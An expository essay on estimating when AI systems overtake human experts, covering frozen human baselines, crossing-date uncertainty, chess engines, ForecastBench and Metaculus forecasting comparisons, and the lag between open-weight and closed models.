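The table compares four cases. For chess, it uses the engines' gain of about 30 points a year against people and the top players' gain of about 5. How fast experts improve in the other cases is unknown, so the table uses an assumed rate of 20 per cent a year, or 0.26 of a doubling. On METR's tasks, this means experts work 1.2 times as fast each year as the year before, and on TasteVal, the computing they need falls by a factor of 1.2 each year.

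| Case | Machines' gain a year | Experts' gain a year | Closing rate | Exaggeration by a frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1989–2003 | 30 points | 5 points | 25 points | 20% |
| METR's time horizon since 2023 | 2.79 doublings | 0.26 doublings | 2.53 doublings | 10% |
| TasteVal since December 2025 | 4.00 doublings | 0.26 doublings | 3.74 doublings | 7% |
| TasteVal before December 2025 | 0.86 doublings | 0.26 doublings | 0.59 doublings | 44% |

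With METR's data, freezing the human baseline makes the doubling time look like 131 days instead of 144. That 13-day difference is smaller than the effect of METR's change of tasks, which shortened the doubling time since 2024 by 20 days. The choice of tasks therefore matters more than the age of the human times when estimating how fast today's systems are gaining on programmers. The same human progress would matter much more in the slower period of TasteVal.

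Even slow progress by human experts can change who is ahead. Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.3, with a lower limit of 1.15. If the experts improved by 20 per cent a year, the multiplier would fall to 1.9 after one year, with an interval of 0.96 to 3.6, and Opus 5.5 would no longer be clearly ahead. The experts would catch up after about four and a half years. Researchers can therefore rely on an old baseline when a machine has an enormous lead, but they need to test the experts again when it is near parity.

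Experts who adopt AI can improve much faster than 20 per cent a year. In METR's experiments, developers took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in early 2025, and those who returned later that year took 0.82 times as long. Taken at face value, these results mean that assisted work became about 1.45 times as fast. If that change took a year, METR's horizon would grow by about 2.3 doublings a year instead of 2.8 when measured in the time assisted programmers need. The frozen baseline would then exaggerate the closing rate by about 24 per cent, although the developer studies are so imprecise that the true figure could be close to zero or several times as large.

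## When will one side overtake the other, and how far can a trend tell?

If a machine is g points behind the experts, and its closing rate stays at c points a year, it draws level after

T = g / c

years. A machine that is 100 points behind and gains 30 points a year on the experts needs 3.3 years. The answer is very sensitive to errors in c. Suppose the closing rate has a standard error of 25 points a year, slightly less than in the elite chess games from 1998 to 2003.

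| Closing rate | Points a year | Years until level |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard errors higher | 80 | 1.25 |
| One standard error higher | 55 | 1.8 |
| Central estimate | 30 | 3.3 |
| One standard error lower | 5 | 20 |
| Two standard errors lower | −20 | Never |

An error of 25 points brings the date forward by a year and a half in one direction but delays it by almost 17 years in the other. This is because T depends on 1/c, which grows without limit as c approaches zero.

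Large errors in c are normal because c is the difference between two rates, and subtracting the rates doesn't cancel their errors. Suppose machines gain 70 points a year with a standard error of 15, and humans gain 40 with a standard error of 20. Then c is only 30 points a year, but if the errors are independent, its standard error is √(15² + 20²) = 25. The date can therefore be very uncertain even when both rates are fairly well measured.

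If the error follows a bell curve and there is no other evidence, the machine in the example has a 66 per cent chance of catching up within five years, a 79 per cent chance within ten, and a 12 per cent chance of never catching up. Because it may never catch up, there is no average date for when it will, so it is more informative to give the chance that it catches up by a particular year.

More data would help, but slowly. If the standard error of 25 came from five years of games, another five years of games at the same rate would reduce it to about 9, but by then the machine would probably have overtaken the experts.

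The closing rate can also change over time. If it falls by 4 points every year, the machine closes 30t − 2t² points in t years and catches up after five years instead of 3.3. If it falls by 5 points every year, the machine gets within 10 points of the experts after six years and then falls further behind again. With a standard error of 25 on the rate, nobody could tell in advance which of these two outcomes to expect.

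The choice of human baseline can matter just as much. In the earlier example with three baselines, that choice alone moved the crossing from less than two years away to never.

### Dating the crossing in chess

In chess, the formula works well in hindsight. Grandmasters led by about 300 points in the early 1990s, and the gap closed by about 25 points a year up to 2003, which gives a crossing after 12 years, in about 2005. Most of the games used to calculate that rate were played later, so nobody could have made this forecast in the early 1990s.

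Even with hindsight, the date when chess engines overtook the best human players depends on the rating scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts it in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish SSDF list. Kasparov's record of 2851 was on the FIDE list, so the comparison relies on where SSDF set the level of its own ratings.

Without the 100-point cut of 2000, the top engine would have been rated about 2910 in July 2003 and would have passed Kasparov's record about a year earlier. If the list instead kept drifting upwards by 10 points a year after the cut, Rybka's 2902 was about 60 points too high, and the engine had not quite caught up in 2006. A straight line fitted to the results of the elite games from 1998 to 2006 crosses zero in about 2001, but there were so few games that the date could be off by several years.

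AI Impacts estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. It counts from 1957, when a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts a machine at about 800 points, roughly the level of a human beginner. Moravec gave no source for the number, and another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. Counting from 1950 to 2006 gives 56 years, while 1957 to 2001 gives 44. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the crossing took about half a century. The year it ended is uncertain by about five years, which is a long time for anyone trying to forecast it.

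### Language models against superforecasters

Machines and human experts now seem to be about level at forecasting. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of prediction. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen and which wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

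ForecastBench compares superforecasters with language models. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the models get 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data such as inflation figures. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

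Each forecast gets a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Raw Brier scores are comparable only when everyone answers the same questions, and the newer models have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues therefore adjust the scores for question difficulty. Suppose model A averages 0.15 on questions where a typical forecaster would average 0.20, and model B averages 0.12 on questions where a typical forecaster would average 0.14. A has the worse raw score but beats the typical forecaster by 0.05, while B beats it by only 0.02.

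The difficulty estimate for dataset questions treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. A chain of intermediate models that answered questions in common then links the superforecasters of 2024 to the models of 2026. Errors can add up along this chain, as they can on the Swedish engine list. For market questions, the market's Brier score measures difficulty. If traders have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps by using AI, recent questions look easier than they are, and recent models look worse.

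In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues projected parity in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The interval for market questions alone was much more lopsided, running from 12 months before the projected date of March 2026 to 33 months after it.

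Oddly, the projected date for the overall score was later than the dates for both of its halves, which were June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. This is probably because no single model was best at both. OpenAI's o3 led on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, so a combination of the two would have caught up sooner than either model alone.

A few months later, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) put the gap at 0.017 and the previous year's progress at 0.015. The formula gives 0.017 / 0.015 = 1.1 years from October 2025, when the xAI system that shared the lead among the machines was tested. The result is again November 2026, the date the paper projected. These figures imply that the superforecasters' score had worsened from 0.081 to about 0.085, although they had made no new forecasts. The estimates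 of difficulty may have changed, or more of the old questions may have resolved. At 0.016 a year, this revision alone brought the projected date of parity three months closer.

### Have the models caught up?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, ranked a system from Cassi AI highest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system was slightly ahead of the superforecasters.

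Parity is plausible, but "statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test found no clear difference, and Sonas found no more than that in 2003. The institute tested whether superforecasters were more accurate and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the others. A p-value of 0.15 means the superforecasters led by about one standard error.

The more systems compete, the more likely it is that one will appear to overtake the human experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warns that some system will eventually pass a fixed mark by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. If twenty systems all trailed the mark by one standard error and their errors were independent, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one came out ahead. The real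 chance is lower because the systems answer many of the same questions. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, but three had fallen behind again by April as more questions resolved.

Market questions pose a further problem because participants can see the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. If both sides stay near the market price, they will get similar scores, even when one is much better at forecasting independently.

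The comparison also holds superforecasters at their 2024 performance. If they have improved by 0.004 a year since then, a quarter as fast as the models, the gap in October 2025 would have been 0.022 instead of 0.017, and it would have been closing by 0.012 a year instead of 0.016. Parity would then move from November 2026 to August 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to ask superforecasters for new predictions in autumn 2026, which would make this correction unnecessary.

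### Contests that test people again

The forecasting platform Metaculus measures human performance again in each of its contests between bots and professional forecasters, whom it calls "Pros". The Pros answer some of the same questions as the bots, and the bots can't see their answers. For the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast and those of ten bots into another. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions.

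*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score against the Pros in all six contests. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's score against Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A straight line through the first four results shows the bots falling another 3.5 points behind each quarter, so in mid-2025 the formula would not have predicted a crossing. In the next contest, which began in January 2026, the bots were almost level. The early decline may have been chance, since Metaculus points out that a constant score of −15 would also have fitted those four results.

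The latest results don't give a useful date either. From spring to summer 2026 the bots gained one point, a rate that would close the remaining 0.26-point gap in about a month. But Wilson's p-value implies a standard error of about 3.6 points for that gain, and if the true gain were one standard error lower, the bots would be losing ground. The gap itself has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots may already have been ahead.

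The result also depends on which bots and people are compared. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer contest, far worse than the team of the ten best bots. Individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in spring. So the best person may still be ahead of the best bot, even though the Pro and bot teams are about level.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could surpass the Pros by mid-2027. The projection was based on ordinary language models with a standard prompt, while the best bots in the contests add their own software for research and combining forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites another Metaculus estimate that such additions are equivalent to nine months of progress. Moving the projected date nine months earlier gives autumn 2026, which fits the contest results well.

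On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. AIs also took second and fifth place. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the press that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The cup has new human results every season, but only from people who choose to enter. Hindustan Times notes that they are not necessarily the best forecasters, so the cup may not include many of the top experts. It also notes that human forecasters already use AI for research, so the human baseline is partly AI-assisted. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, treats cup placings as "exhibition results". A bot can also win without being better than the people. If half of the twenty strongest entrants were bots and all twenty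 were equally good, a bot would win half the cups on average.

Even a clear win would apply only to the kinds of question in the contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions. But the experts its author spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI may therefore overtake human forecasters at different times on different kinds of question.

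### Races between AI developers

When both sides are machines, testers can give old and new models from each side the same tests at any time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' computers.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. This is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second covers only five months.

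Epoch AI calculates the lag by taking the best open model on each day and finding the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because one can count as having caught up while its estimated score is still lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

Multiplying a lag by the rate at which the leading models improve converts it into points. Epoch AI's scores rose at a rate of about 13 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At a round 15 points a year, a four-month lag is 15 × 4/12 = 5 points. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same lag is 10 points.

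| Leaders' progress | A four-month lag in points | An eight-point gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 5 | 6.4 |
| 30 points a year | 10 | 3.2 |

The lag can therefore stay the same in months while the gap widens in points. If the gap stayed at 8 points instead, the lag would halve, and the followers would seem to be catching up without having gained any points on the leaders. The table also shows why Epoch AI's figures of four months and 8 points don't match. At 15 points a year, 8 points is 6.4 months, close to the result of the stricter test.

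The same thing can happen with a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as the closed model GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the open model was 9 points behind with a lag of less than four months.

The lag in months is useful for estimating when anyone will be able to download a model with today's best abilities, while the gap in points measures how much better the best closed model is today. A constant lag does not lead to a crossing in either unit. If open models repeat the leaders' progress four months later, the gap in points stays the same while progress is steady and widens while progress speeds up.

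The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The overall figure may be too low for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. If a developer has had a better model for three months without releasing it, a measured lag of four months is really seven.
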